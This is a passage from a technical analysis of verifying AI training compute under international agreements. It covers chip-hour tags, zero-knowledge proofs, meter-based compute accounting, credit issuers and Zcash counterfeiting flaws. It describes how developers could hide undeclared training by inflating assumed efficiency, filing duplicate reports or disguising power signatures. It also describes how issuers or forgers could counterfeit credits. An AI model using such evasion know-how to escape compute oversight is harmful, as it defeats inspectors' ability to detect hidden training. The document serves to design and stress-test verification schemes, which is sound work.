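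This would give strong evidence, but it requires new hardware. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, chips with built-in secure processors would replace ordinary ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Ansari judges that counting operations on the chip still needs research and development, and cites an assessment that there are no working prototypes.

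Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a design that can be added to existing data centres. Network taps copy everything that crosses the boundary around a group of AI servers and send out only hashes of it. The developer keeps the original data and a manifest of what each stretch of hashes represents. The verifier can later pick stretches at random to check. Separate computers, trusted by different parties, then repeat the work inside a sealed environment and release a verdict only if they agree.

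The taps don't timestamp the hashes, because a compromised tap could hide stolen data in the last digits of a timestamp. Instead, the developer and the verifier each record when the hashes arrive. Cankaya expects the evidence to identify every forward pass (one passage of data through a model), the hardware that ran it and when it ran.

A run identifier needs this kind of link. Each stretch of hashes comes from one group of machines during one period, so a registry could require every report to list the stretches it accounts for. It could then reject any stretch that an earlier report has listed, so that A and B couldn't both claim it.

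The design is easier to apply to running a finished model than to training one. Servers that answer customers' requests work in groups of a few hundred chips with modest outside traffic. The chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, so the boundary may have to surround the whole cluster, or the taps may have to sample its much faster internal links. Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft and leaves comparing declared work with the hardware's capacity to a later version. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops the taps in more detail, doesn't address undeclared chips.

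Both approaches also reveal to the verifier where the work took place. A tap's hashes come from a known building, which normally has a known owner.

### A tag for every chip-hour

The following construction keeps the link to a machine and an hour but hides which machine it was. It combines Shavit's chips, which can sign messages with a private key, with the hidden membership proofs that Zcash uses for coins. The construction isn't a published proposal, and no chip on the market is known to support it.

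1. When a chip joins the registry of chips, it creates a long random key, k. The registry adds Hash(k) to a Merkle tree.
2. For each hour, h, the chip produces one tag, Hash(k, h).
3. The developer collects the tags for all the chip-hours in its run and submits them with its report. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each tag comes from a different chip-hour, using a key in the tree and an hour in the reporting period. It doesn't reveal the keys or the hours.
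4. The registry compares the tags with its list of used ones. If any tag is already there, it refuses the report. Otherwise, it adds them all to the list.

The reporter can't vary a tag, because the registered key and the hour determine it. If A and B both report their joint run, they need the same tags, and the second report fails. The tags look like random numbers to anyone without the keys, so they can't trace them to a chip.

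At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, A's base run takes 69 million chip-hours and so needs 69 million tags, which take up 2.2 GB at 32 bytes each. At 50% of peak speed, the run would need about 56 million tags, or 1.8 GB. If ten million chips ran all year, the registry would add 2.8 TB of tags, which a few ordinary disks can hold.

The proof should also take little computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measure the size of a proof in constraints, the small equations that the proof system has to check. They estimate about 75 constraints for a suitable hash and 1,500 for a path through a tree with 30 levels, and assume that one AI chip can process a million constraints per second. With one path for each of A's 100,000 chips and one hash for each tag, the proof has about 5.4 billion constraints and would take one chip an hour and a half. Even if the proof needed a hundred times as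 much computation, that would still be a tiny fraction of what the training run used.

The registry can also use tags to match a developer's report with its cloud provider's. If A rents its chips from P, P can attach the same tags to its host record. The registry would allow each tag to appear once in a developer's report and once in a host record. It could then pair the report with the record and count the run once, without knowing either company's name.

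At a second site, inspectors could pick some busy chip-hours and ask for proof that their tags are on the used list. A's report for the run at P's data centre wouldn't provide this proof, because it contains only the tags of P's chips. The proof should hide the tags themselves, since an inspector who saw one could look up the report that used it.

A tag doesn't show what the chip did during the hour, so A could overstate a run's compute by attaching an idle chip's tags to it. The check for this is to compare declared work with chip-hours. The firmware could also make overstatement harder by signing each tag together with the hash of the training plan logged before the run.

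### Why the issuer shouldn't know the chip keys

It would be simpler to let the issuer create the chip keys and keep copies. The issuer could then calculate every valid tag itself, and developers wouldn't need zero-knowledge proofs.

But the issuer could also use the keys to identify reporters. Suppose ten million chips are registered and the issuer's computer calculates ten million hashes per second. It could produce every chip's tag for a given hour in one second, and all the tags for a year in less than two and a half hours. The issuer could then look up a tag from A's report and find the chip that produced it. The record of who owns each chip would identify either A or P, whose billing records name A.

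Hiding names elsewhere in the scheme wouldn't help, and neither would a promise not to look. Anyone who stole the keys could do the same search, even on reports filed years earlier. The chips should therefore create their own keys and give the registry only hashes of them. Replacing the keys every year and destroying the old ones after the deadline for corrections would limit the damage from a theft.

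Somebody still has to use the keys to make the proof. Letting a developer hold the keys to its own chips doesn't enable double counting, because knowing a key doesn't give it a second tag for the same hour. For rented chips, P could hold the keys and make the proof for A. P could then recognise A's report, but it already knows about the run from its billing records.

Even with secret keys, the number of tags shows roughly how large a run was, which limits how anonymous A can be.

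### Interrupted and merged runs

Suppose a fault stops A's base run on day 12 and A restarts from a checkpoint saved six hours earlier. The chips have to repeat 600,000 chip-hours of work. A record of total use should include both the lost hours and the repeated ones, and both are counted because they have different tags. With an identifier based on the weights, the repeated work could look like a duplicate.

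If A files one report before the interruption and another afterwards, the second run starts from partly trained weights. This breaks Shavit's rule about random starting points, so the rule needs an exception for continued runs. A could include in its first report a commitment to the final weights, then prove in zero knowledge that the second run started from weights committed to in some accepted report. The registry would count the second report's tags as new compute and the earlier work as inherited. The same proof would work for fine-tuning a base model.

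Tags also prevent double counting when models are merged. A's base run has 69.4 million tags, and each of its two derivatives adds 6.9 million. If A merges the derivatives, adding up their full histories gives about 153 million chip-hours, because the base run is counted twice. The histories contain only about 83 million different tags, and counting each tag once gives the right total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A could keep the combined list private and prove only its size.

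Two jobs sometimes share an hour on the same chip, for example when one run ends at 2.20 and another begins at 2.30. The tag for that hour could go to the job that used more of it. This would credit at most half an hour per chip to the wrong job each time the chips changed jobs, or up to 50,000 chip-hours for a cluster of A's size. Tagging every minute would be more precise, but A's base run would then require 4.2 billion tags, or 133 GB.

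### Corrected reports

If A reports its base run and later finds a mistake, its corrected report will contain tags that are already on the list. The registry can't tell whether A is correcting its entry or someone else is reporting the same run.

A can make its report replaceable by including the hash of a random correction code in it. To replace the report, A files a new one that reveals the code and includes the hash of a new code. The registry checks the code against the original hash, marks the old report as replaced and allows the new one to use the same tags. A can also add any tags it forgot. Anyone can see that the two versions belong together, but the code doesn't reveal who filed them.

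If a developer removes tags from a report because they belong to the wrong chips, the registry should release the tags only after the correction is final. Otherwise, the same tags could be counted in both the old entry and another report. The registry should also keep old versions of each report, since a developer that repeatedly lowers its figures after inspections deserves attention.

B doesn't have the code, so it can't replace A's report of their joint run.

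### Runs across several data centres

A might train one model on 60,000 chips in one data centre and 40,000 in another. Separate reports from the two sites would cause the same problems as separate reports from partners.

If the chips have tags, A collects the tags from both sites and files a single report. Each data centre can file a host record with the tags of its own chips, and the registry can check that every tag on A's list appears in exactly one host record. This works even if the sites belong to different cloud providers that don't share customer data.

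Verifying the training itself is harder. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat this as an open problem for training across several sites, because different parties may control parts of the network and their records have to agree despite delays and clock differences. Tags don't need to line up across sites, so a clock difference of a few minutes between two data centres hardly matters.

A developer that can turn back a chip's clock is a bigger problem. The chip would do new work but produce the tag for an hour that A has already reported, so the new work would get no tag of its own. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists accurate timekeeping among its design requirements. A simpler safeguard would be a counter in the chip that can only move forward. The chip would not start work if its clock showed an earlier hour than the counter.

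## Checking declared work against chip-hours

Chip-hour tags don't show how much training a chip did, so a scheme also needs compute accounting, which works with or without tags. An inspector measures how long the chips in a data centre were active, calculates how long the declared work should have taken, and compares the two.

Double counting can either create a visible surplus of declared work or hide an undeclared run. Suppose developers A and B both report their joint run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which used 83 million chip-hours on cloud provider P's chips. The two reports account for 167 million chip-hours, but P's meters recorded only 83 million, so the surplus exposes the mistake. Now suppose A reports its base run of 69 million chip-hours twice and also trains a secret model that uses as many chip-hours. The reported and metered totals are both 139 million, because the duplicate report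 makes up for the missing report of the secret run.

Matching totals rule out double counting only if the inspector also knows that each declared run is real and different from the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines accounting with re-running random parts of the declared work on trusted chips and looking for submissions that are copies or near-copies of one another. Accounting also supports these checks by limiting the spare compute a developer could use to forge a training record.

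The declared total has to include both the work that the legal counting rules leave out and the work of answering customers' requests. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), leading companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs and plan ahead, and the main difficulty would likely be sorting it by use. For this comparison, putting work in the wrong category matters less than leaving it out, because miscategorized work is still in the total.

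### Why an honest count falls short

The recomputation that saves memory happens within each training step. Calculating how to correct the model requires intermediate results from the prediction the chips have just made. The chips often discard some of these results and calculate them again instead of storing them all. The count of model operations includes each necessary calculation once, while the count of hardware operations also includes the repeats.

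The prediction step accounts for about two of the six training operations per parameter and token, so chips that repeat the whole step perform eight. A's base run of 10^26 model operations therefore takes 1.33 × 10^26 hardware operations. The legal counting rules leave out recomputation, so if A follows them, it declares 10^26. The other 3.3 × 10^25 operations then look like undeclared work, even though A has hidden nothing.

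Efficiency has two measures for the same reason. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into model operations. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) also includes repeated operations. If A's chips run at 53% of their peak speed and a quarter of their operations are repeats, their HFU is 53% and their MFU is 40%.

### Three ways to compare work with chip use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three methods that use sensors outside the chips. The simplest one counts active chip-hours and assumes that the developer trained efficiently:

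chip-hours explained = declared model operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU)

The inspector should choose a high MFU, because a low one would let the same declared work account for more chip-hours, some of which could have been spent on hidden work. Chip-hours are fairly easy to count, since electricity meters on the units that power each server can show when the server was active. The inspector may also need to check the chips' peak speed independently, because a manufacturer could understate it to help a developer from the same country.

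Another method estimates hardware operations from power use. The inspector multiplies the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, and compares the result with

hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU / MFU)

For A, HFU / MFU is 4/3. The strictest choice is to assume a ratio of 1, meaning no recomputation, but this would put honest developers who use recomputation under suspicion. An agreement could instead cap the ratio. It could also ban recomputation, but that would make training much less efficient. Running a finished model normally involves no recomputation, so this method suits inference better than training.

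The last method looks at physical signatures, such as the pattern of power use or network traffic over time. The inspector finds out what the declared work should look like, for example by running it on similar chips, and then calculates

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose signature matches the declared work

Signatures can also support the efficiency method. If A finds a way to train at a higher MFU than the inspector assumed, the change may show up as an unexpected signature.

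An inspector can combine most of these methods, but the strictest versions of the efficiency and power methods conflict when applied to training. A developer may need recomputation to reach the highest possible MFU, but the strictest power calculation assumes no recomputation.

### A gap of 24 million chip-hours

Suppose A declares its base run of 10^26 FLOP as the only work on P's 100,000 chips, and the meters show 8.0 × 10^7 active chip-hours. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second can do 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. How much time the declared run explains depends on the MFU:

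| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Training possible in the unexplained time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^7 | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 6.9 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 35% | 7.9 × 10^7 | 0.06 × 10^7 | 0.08 × 10^25 FLOP |

Lowering the assumed MFU from 50% to 40% removes 1.4 × 10^7 chip-hours from the gap, more than half of it. At just under 35%, the gap disappears. If A really trained at 40%, an inspector who assumes 50% would wrongly suspect it of hiding those chip-hours. But A could also hide the same number of chip-hours by training at 50% and persuading the inspector that it had only reached 40%. That would be enough to train a model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

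Counting the run twice at 50% would account for 1.1 × 10^8 chip-hours, turning the gap of 2.4 × 10^7 into a surplus of 3.1 × 10^7. Inspectors should therefore question surpluses as well as gaps.

The right MFU to assume is hard to determine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that ch  utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% across different kinds of work. It also reports, citing a 2024 source, that developers commonly reach an MFU of around 50% in training. Inspectors could narrow the range by looking at similar models on similar clusters, or by calculating the hardware's maximum efficiency. If an honest developer falls short of the assumed efficiency, the verifier could help it improve, although this might mean sharing technical knowledge with a rival country.

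Errors in the declared total make the comparison even less certain. With the EU's 30% margin, a reported 10^26 FLOP could correspond to between 3.9 × 10^7 and 7.2 × 10^7 chip-hours at an MFU of 50%, so the margin could account for about two-thirds of the gap. Accounting must therefore be based on measured use, like the final charge in a credit scheme.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

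Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, tested the idea behind the power method. They divide a chip's energy use into three parts:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

A power meter shows only total power use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls. On NVIDIA A100 chips, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by a factor of almost two with the data.

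Hidden work's energy use has to fit within the inspector's uncertainty about the energy used by declared work and overhead, and it has to run in the time that declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues use the lower of these two limits, so a chip fully occupied with declared work has no room for hidden work, however uncertain the inspector is about the chip's energy use.

The researchers express the result as a share of the declared type of work the chip could do at full speed throughout. Even if the inspector knows the number format of the declared work, the worst-case limit is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because chips run some number formats faster than others. The limit is cautious because it assumes that everything favours the operator at once. In a direct test, however, they ran hidden work worth 0.41 without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used.

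Further checks and assumptions reduce the limit:

- Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own chips lowers it to 0.34, assuming the energy use of the two sets of chips differs only slightly. The verifier must also know the clock speed of the operator's chips, and there is no deployable way to measure that from outside. Without it, the limit stays at about 1.
- Assuming as well that the hidden work resembles one of two realistic model computations lowers it to 0.071.
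- Ruling out the low overhead of a chip that hasn't started work lowers it to 0.059.

These figures come from single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues don't extend them to a whole data centre. If the figures applied to P's site, the 8.0 × 10^7 chip-hours would represent a peak capacity of 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A limit of 0.34 would then leave room for 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a second base run, and even a limit of 0.059 would leave room for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The researchers also used the chips' own energy counters, and an outside meter would probably be less precise.

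All these limits assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm. A duplicate report breaks that assumption by declaring a second run that never happened. The energy that run would have used can then hide undeclared work, so the inspector has to remove duplicates before relying on the power calculation.

### What signatures can and can't distinguish

The signature method has done better, though only in small tests. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used five-second recordings of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 chip, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that Gargiulo and Kulp's software identified training with 97% accuracy on model families it hadn't seen.

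Kimpson's own experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip running a small model with 168 million parameters. The software learned what the chip's current looked like when it was idle or running a finished model, and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When it monitored the chip continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

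The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. The monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time when the recording left out idle time, so that fault was obvious. But if the recording included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors therefore need to witness the recording and later test the monitor with work they know to be forbidden. They should also record on several days, because a monitor based on a short recording from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

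An alarm showed only that the chip was doing something undeclared. The software couldn't tell training from non-AI work because both received similar scores. To catch double counting, the inspector may need to distinguish one training run from another. If A declares one run and secretly trains a second model of the same design, both may produce much the same signature, though Kimpson didn't test this.

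A power meter for a whole building can also detect training. Large runs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026), a meter that took at least two readings a second caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it also caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers found.

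This could expose A if A trained a model at a site where it had declared only inference. It wouldn't show how much compute the training used, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm.

### Why meters make anonymity harder

Large data centres are hard to keep anonymous. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Each power meter, like a network tap, belongs to a known site. If the inspector matches an unnamed report to P's meter, the reporter must be one of P's customers, and if only A is large enough to have made the report, the match identifies A. Power readings also show when a run started and how long it lasted, which a rival could compare with A's product launches.

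Measuring power use more accurately can also reveal more about a site's activity. A few ordinary meters can record the power use of a whole building, but their readings include cooling and other equipment, which the inspector has to subtract. A sensor on each chip avoids the error this introduces but shows which parts of the site were busy and when. Ansari describes perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally in tension.

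The provider audits that Avellar and Grunewald describe avoid the problem by naming customers, so an inspector who finds a discrepancy knows which customer to ask. If customers were anonymous, the inspector would know only that there was a discrepancy somewhere at the site. A provider that has no direct measurement can apply a default utilisation rate to the hours it billed.

### Reconciling totals without naming customers

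The simplest solution is for P to report one total for all the declared work at its site. The inspector compares this total with the meters and never sees a list of customers. This needs no cryptography, but it hides customers only if several use similar amounts. If A accounts for 69 million of the site's 80 million chip-hours, the total nearly reveals the size of A's run.

Combining figures from several sites would hide A better, but it would also combine their errors. If ten sites each hosted a run like A's, the difference between an MFU of 40% and 50% would be 139 million chip-hours, as much as two base runs take. Totals also can't show that A used the same training record at two sites, because each site's figures would balance.

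Commitments could hide each customer's share. The following construction, which isn't a published proposal for AI compute, uses the same kind of commitment as Anonymous Credit Tokens. Adding several of these commitments together gives a commitment to the sum of the numbers inside them.

1. Each customer commits to the number of chip-hours that its declared work explains at P's site. It gives P the number and the random blinding number it used.
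2. P adds up the commitments, the chip-hours and the blinding numbers.
3. P opens only the combined commitment, and the inspector compares the total with the meters.

Suppose A commits to 69.4 million chip-hours, B to 6 million and C to 4 million. The inspector sees the total of 79.4 million but not the individual shares. The meter reads 80 million, so 0.6 million chip-hours are unexplained. P could also keep the total secret and give a zero-knowledge proof that the total is within an agreed distance of the reading.

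Each customer would also have to prove that its figure comes from a report the registry has accepted, and that it hasn't used the same figure at another site. Chip-hour tags could link the figure to the report. Without that link, A could give the registry one number and the inspector another.

The sums would take little computation, but if A overstates its chip-hours, the combined total will be too high by the same amount. In a small group, the total can also reveal individual shares. If A and B are P's only customers and P publishes the total, each can subtract its own share to find the other's.

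A neutral evaluation facility, like the jointly trusted cluster in Shavit's design, could check whether the figures are true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the developer supervises their use and controls what information leaves. Both sides can examine the checking program in advance and limit its output to pass or fail.

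For compute accounting, P would bring its billing records and meter logs to the facility, and its customers would bring their training records. There, the program could compare names, re-run parts of the training and look for near-copies of the same run. It would then release one result for the whole site. Unlike the other two approaches, this could expose a false declaration even when the totals match.

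The facility would hold the names, at least briefly, so everyone would have to trust its security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the necessary infrastructure "a tall order". A practical scheme could routinely compare site totals and use the facility only for a random sample of sites and those with large discrepancies.

### Which parts are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI compute. Cloud billing records, physical inspections and coarse power monitoring are deployable now, and together they are enough for a rough version of the efficiency method. Identifying types of work is also deployable where operators cooperate, but reliably detecting operators who try to hide needs more engineering.

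More precise tools, such as proofs of training and secure processors attached to each chip, still need research and development. So does secure on-chip counting. H100 chips already have counters that track FLOP, but these are meant for debugging, and operators can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, plus four years to deploy them widely.

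Ansari's abstract describes on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware-based enforcement as the least mature of the mechanisms that treaty verification most needs. The paper's detailed ratings put a few other mechanisms lower still, in a "speculative" category, including a system that would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically. Compute accounting doesn't depend on any of the speculative mechanisms.

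Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Experiments by Kimpson, alone and with colleagues, have since produced the first such figures, but from one chip and from simulations. Nobody has yet published a test that uses outside meters to account for compute across a working data centre. Precise results might also require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every AI chip.

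Even with good sensors, some chip-hours will remain unexplained. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so the same unexplained share could later be enough to train a more dangerous model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore describes outside sensors as most suitable for the early years of an agreement.

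## Choosing issuers, keys and setup

Meters can show how much work a site's chips did, but not whether the credits spent on that work were genuine. For that, everyone depends on the issuer, which can undo single counting without breaking any cryptography. Besides keeping the list of spent credits, it has four duties:

1. Admit each real party once. If developer A also registers a subsidiary, it gets two allowances of 1,500,000 credits. Both sets of credits pass every check, so only ownership records can expose the trick.
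2. Issue credits only against registered chips or an agreed cap. If the issuer gives B 500,000 too many, those credits also work normally. The excess shows only when someone compares the issuer's records with the chip registry or the cap.
3. Guard its private key. A thief with a copy can create credits, and the issuer may never notice.
4. Give every developer the same public key. A special key for A would leave the count correct but mark A's payments. The difference shows as soon as A and B compare keys.

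An issuer can identify A's payments by giving A one public key and everyone else another. When an anonymous payment arrives, the issuer tries both private keys, and the one that works shows whether A is the payer. The proof that comes with A's token doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the issuer used the key it gave to A. An honest change of key can also identify A. If the issuer replaces its key in June and only A has requested credits since, the first payment under the new key must be A's. The issuer should therefore change keys for everyone at once, when the yearly label changes.

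### Registered chips as the basis for credits

If each company gets an allowance, company A can get a second one by registering a subsidiary. Setting the allowance per chip removes this incentive, because A and its subsidiary have the same total number of chips however they register.

An article in the magazine Asterisk describes how a chip registry could work. Fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove. The registry would record each chip's number and owner, along with any sale, damage or retirement. According to the article, a government agency is the most plausible body to run it, but an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do so. Anyone with many chips would also register large training runs in advance, probably with the same body.

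The registry should accept new numbers only from manufacturers, so that a developer can't report chips that don't exist. Buyers should confirm each sale, because otherwise a seller could claim to have sold chips that it still has.

Suppose A, B and C each control 100,000 chips and the issuer grants 15 credits per chip, so each receives 1,500,000 credits. If A registers 10,000 of its chips twice, it receives another 150,000 credits, enough for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total issued rises from 4,500,000 to 4,650,000.

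A treaty could instead fix the total at 4,500,000 and divide it in proportion to chips. The same trick would then raise A's share to about 1,597,000 and reduce B's and C's to about 1,452,000 each. The total would stay at the cap, and B and C would have a reason to check the register.

Chip numbers alone set a loose limit on credits. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 chips can use 12.6 million credits in a year, more than eight times A's allowance. A scheme that only records compute use can issue credits up to that capacity, but one that caps use has to issue fewer.

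Rented chips can also be counted twice if the issuer gives credits for them to both cloud provider P, as the owner, and A, as the user. The simplest rule is to issue credits only to the registered owner, who passes them on with the rental contract. P should request a separate token for each customer, because the transfer method described earlier moves a whole token.

### Why a dishonest issuer's credits look genuine

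An issuer of Anonymous Credit Tokens can create extra credits by playing both parts in the protocol. It picks a nullifier and a blinding number, chooses an amount and signs the result with its private key, x. The token has the same form as A's. When someone spends it, the issuer's other staff see a new nullifier, as they do with every honest payment, so the privacy that protects A also prevents them from detecting the counterfeit.

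Schlesinger and Katz's guarantee against forgery therefore applies only if the issuer is honest. A single employee who copies the 32-byte key could do as much damage as dishonest management.

Publishing totals is the simplest remedy. The totals reveal little during the year because developers' unused credits can hide counterfeits. But the issuer could require everyone to return unused credits before the label expires. Suppose A uses 1,200,000 credits and returns 300,000, while B and C each use 800,000 and return 700,000. The total is 4,500,000, which matches the number issued. If someone also spent 200,000 forged credits, the total would be 4,700,000.

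A lost token would weaken this check, because forged credits could replace the lost ones. The issuer could also leave forged payments out of the total. It should therefore publish the nullifier and amount of each payment, so P can check that the list includes the receipts its customers showed.

Several issuers can share the private key so that none of them can sign alone. The mathematics is the same as in the RLN scheme, where it takes two points on a line to reveal a key. With the toy line used there, y = 42 + 17x, three states could each hold one of the points (1, 59), (2, 76) and (3, 93). Any two of them could use the key together.

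In a real system, the states would calculate with their points without ever assembling the key. They would also have to create the key jointly, because anyone who made it and then divided it would have seen all of it.

With Anonymous Credit Tokens, issuers can easily share the work of checking payments, because it involves multiplying a curve point by x. Each issuer multiplies the point by its own share of x, and they combine the results. Issuing tokens is harder to share because the formula divides by e + x, which requires a longer joint calculation. Schlesinger and Katz's draft doesn't include this calculation, so a treaty body would have to add it.

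Requiring more signatures makes credits harder to forge but lets fewer states block issuing. If any three of five states can sign, three dishonest states can forge credits, and three can stop all issuing by refusing to cooperate. If four must sign, forgery takes four states, but two can stop all issuing. Joint signing doesn't solve the problem of A's subsidiary if all the states accept the same false ownership papers.

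A public log of the issuer's keys helps prevent the issuer from marking users by giving them different keys. The issuer can add keys to the log but can't remove any, and A rejects any key that isn't there. Since the issuer could show A and B different logs, they should compare a hash of the whole log. They should also check that it lists only one key for each period. With so few developers, printing the key in an official journal would work nearly as well. Neither method detects a stolen key.

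An outside auditor has the best chance of finding A's subsidiary, because the auditor can compare company ownership, the chip registry and the record of credits issued. The auditor can also inspect the device that holds the private key, but the device may look untouched even if a thief copied the key last year. A sensible scheme would therefore combine joint signing with audits of who receives credits, and use the yearly totals to catch what both miss.

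### How a trusted setup works

In a public registry, even the issuer can't add credits secretly, because every new entry shows its amount. A false proof is more dangerous, since it could let someone spend credits that the registry never contained. Zerocash relies on a trusted setup to prevent false proofs.

The prover first turns its statement into a polynomial, which is an expression such as x² − 3x + 2. In a simplified version with two rules, the polynomial P(x) equals 0 at x = 1 if the old entry is in the tree, and equals 0 at x = 2 if the amounts add up. If both are true, P(x) is a multiple of T(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2). The prover therefore has to show that P(x) = H(x) · T(x) for some polynomial H(x). The setup makes a short proof possible:

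1. The organisers pick a secret random number, τ.
2. They publish the curve points G, τ·G, τ²·G and so on. The points hide τ in the same way that k·H2 hides k in Anonymous Credit Tokens.
3. They delete τ.
4. To make a proof, A combines the published points to get disguised values of P(τ) and H(τ), without learning τ.
5. The verifier checks that P(τ) equals H(τ) · T(τ). It does this with a pairing, an operation that can multiply two disguised values.

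If A has broken a rule, the two sides are different polynomials. They can agree at only a few of the enormous number of possible values of τ, and A doesn't know the actual value, so it can't deliberately choose polynomials that agree there.

Someone who kept τ could construct a false proof that passes the check at τ. In a small example where numbers wrap around at 101, suppose τ = 7 and the false polynomial is P(x) = x + 53. It equals 54 at x = 1 and 55 at x = 2, so it breaks both rules. But P(7) = 60 and T(7) = 30, so the forger passes the check by setting H(x) = 2. If τ had been 10, the same forgery would have failed, because P(10) = 63 while 2 × T(10) = 144, which wraps around to 43.

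A setup ceremony divides the secret τ among several participants. The first might pick 3 and publish 3·G. The second multiplies this by 36 to get 108·G, which is the same as 7·G in the toy version. Each then deletes their own number. Recovering τ requires every participant's number, so τ stays secret if at least one participant really deletes theirs. This suits a treaty between rivals, because each state can take part and then needs to trust only itself.

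### Zcash's ceremonies and two counterfeiting flaws

Zcash held its first ceremony in 2016, with six participants. Dozens of people took part in a later ceremony for Sapling, the network's 2018 upgrade.

The first system had a flaw that even a completely honest ceremony could not have prevented. Fortune (2019) reported that Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, found an error in an influential paper on which the proofs relied by following the mathematics back to the setup. According to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), an entry in a database of software flaws, the setup produced extra values that let a cheating prover bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

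The ceremony's transcript contained the extra values, so an attacker needed the transcript but not τ. The Block's *Zcash Company discloses fixes to counterfeit vulnerability on the Zcash network* (2019) dates the discovery to March 2018. The Sapling upgrade removed the flaw in October 2018, and the company disclosed the flaw in February 2019.

Nobody can be certain that the flaw was never exploited. According to a reply in the forum discussion *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, perfect counterfeiting would leave no cryptographic trace. Gabizon searched the blockchain for signs of a careless forger, such as proofs that reused parts of earlier ones, and found none.

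Zcash's next hidden pool, Orchard, opened in May 2022. It uses the Halo 2 proof system, which needs no trusted setup, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability*. Orchard too had a flaw that allowed counterfeiting. Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, released the day before, according to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* by Wilcox, McGee and Hornby. One rule was too loose, so the system accepted false inputs to a multiplication. In a private test, Hornby's program created unlimited fake coins.

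Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* quotes the head of a Zcash development company, who blamed the handwritten rules rather than the underlying cryptography. Removing the setup secret had eliminated only one way to forge a proof.

The repair is a useful model for a compute registry. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the developers disabled Orchard before fixing it, because an immediate fix would have shown attackers where to look. Orchard was back after about 24 hours. A pause of that length would barely affect an AI developer planning a 29-day run, so the registry's rules should allow for one.

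### What a public tally can show

Zcash hides amounts inside a pool but reveals them when value enters or leaves. Anyone can therefore subtract what has left from what has entered to calculate how much should still be inside. If more has left than entered, some of it must have been counterfeit. Zcash's developers call this check the turnstile.

A normal balance does not rule out forgery. Suppose a forger creates 600,000 fake credits in a pool that holds 4,500,000 real ones. The tally doesn't change while the fakes stay inside. When the forger withdraws them, it falls to 3,900,000, which still looks normal. The forgery becomes detectable only when honest owners try to withdraw more than 3,900,000 credits, and even then the tally can't be used to identify which credits were fake.

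After the Orchard flaw, Zcash opened a new pool, Ironwood, and closed the old one to new deposits. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains that the network had used the same method to move funds from its original pool to Sapling. By 30 July 2026, owners had moved just over 410,000 coins to Ironwood, and about 3.29 million were still in Orchard, according to the investment firm Galaxy. By late November, Ironwood held about 85% of all hidden coins, CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* reports. The tally becomes more informative as the old pool empties, because fewer unclaimed coins remain that could mask any withdrawal of fakes.

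Galaxy describes any counterfeit coins as permanently quarantined. This is true of the total, since no more coins can leave the pool than entered it. But a commenter under Wilcox and colleagues' post points out that a fast forger could move fake coins out before the honest owners moved theirs, and the last honest owners would bear the loss. The forum thread *How does turnstile defense against counterfeiting work* confirms that if the defence closes a pool, the legitimate funds left inside are also lost.

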